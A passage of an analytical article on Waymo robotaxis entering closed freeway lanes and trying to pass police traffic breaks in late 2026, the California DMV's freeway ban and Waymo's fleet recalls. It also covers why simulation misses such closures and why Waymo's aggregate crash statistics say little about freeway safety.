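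On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding traffic back. Waymo released a software update the same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more Waymo cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

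The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called the service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into construction zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

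On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo had already fixed the junction problem with a software update. It still had no permanent fix for closed lanes by the end of November, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

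### Failures that perfect traffic would miss

None of the failures that California cited was a cut-in or a merge. A simulator could perfectly reproduce how surrounding drivers cut in and merge, yet never test the vehicle in the situations where Waymo's cars failed, such as a coned-off lane, a ramp-closure sign or a police car holding back traffic.

The police manoeuvre is called a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This gives crews ahead time to clear debris or a crash. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past, and police blocked its way.

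An ordinary rule-based driver might make the same mistake. An IDM driver, for example, responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. Suppose a patrol car slows traffic to 13 metres per second and then weaves into the next lane. The IDM driver behind it now has an empty lane ahead, so with the typical values it accelerates at 0.7 metres per second squared and gains about nine metres on the patrol car in five seconds. Human drivers mostly hold back because they understand what the lights and the weaving mean. To simulate a traffic break, a tester therefore has to program both the patrol car and other drivers' responses to it.

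Waymo may have simulated many closures before the incidents, but the simulated closures may have been easier to recognise than real ones, with cones in neat rows or signs in the expected places. The failures after each correction are more informative than the first ones, because Waymo presumably tested the July and November updates before releasing them, and cars still entered closed lanes. This suggests that its tests did not represent the full variety of closures on real roads, although the problem could also be how the company decided which version was ready.

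In a city, a police officer who waves drivers through a red light overrides the signal, just as cones override lane markings on a highway. Hogan argues that such situations are hard for robotaxis because driving is partly social, and people resolve unusual cases by reading one another's intentions. The recall for hand-directed junctions shows that Waymo's difficulty with temporary instructions extends beyond freeways.

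The same mistake is more dangerous at high speed. On the assumptions used earlier, a car that notices road workers ahead needs 94 metres to stop from 30 metres per second and 17 metres from 10 metres per second. A car that has passed a ramp-closure sign on a highway may also have no safe way back, whereas a car on a city street can often turn off at the next corner.

### What Waymo's crash figures say about freeways

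Waymo responded that the Route 101 incidents "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and pointed to its overall safety record. Sataua reports the company's figures, which cover more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to June 2026. Waymo says its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers in similar conditions, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

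These figures combine freeways with all other roads. Public freeway rides had run for only about six months before the May pause, so freeways probably account for a small share of the miles. If that share were 5%, and human drivers had the same injury-crash rate on both kinds of road, an 86% reduction on other roads would produce the overall 82% reduction even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers on freeways.

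The figures for serious crashes are even weaker evidence about freeways. If freeways made up 5% of Waymo's miles, it would have driven 13.5 million miles on them. Human drivers on US interstates would cause fewer than 0.1 deaths over that distance, so even an ordinary driver would be expected to have a record with no deaths. The pedestrian figure mostly reflects streets where people walk. On a freeway, the people on foot are often construction workers, whom the DMV was trying to protect.

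Crash counts leave out closed-lane incidents that don't end in a collision, however close the car came to a worker. The figures also don't cover October and November, when the incidents happened. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

A more useful figure would be the share of closures that Waymo's cars handle correctly. If they met 3,000 varied closures without entering one, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they fail in fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could stage many of these closures in simulation or on a test track, but the estimate would apply to real freeways only if the staged closures were as varied and untidy as real ones.
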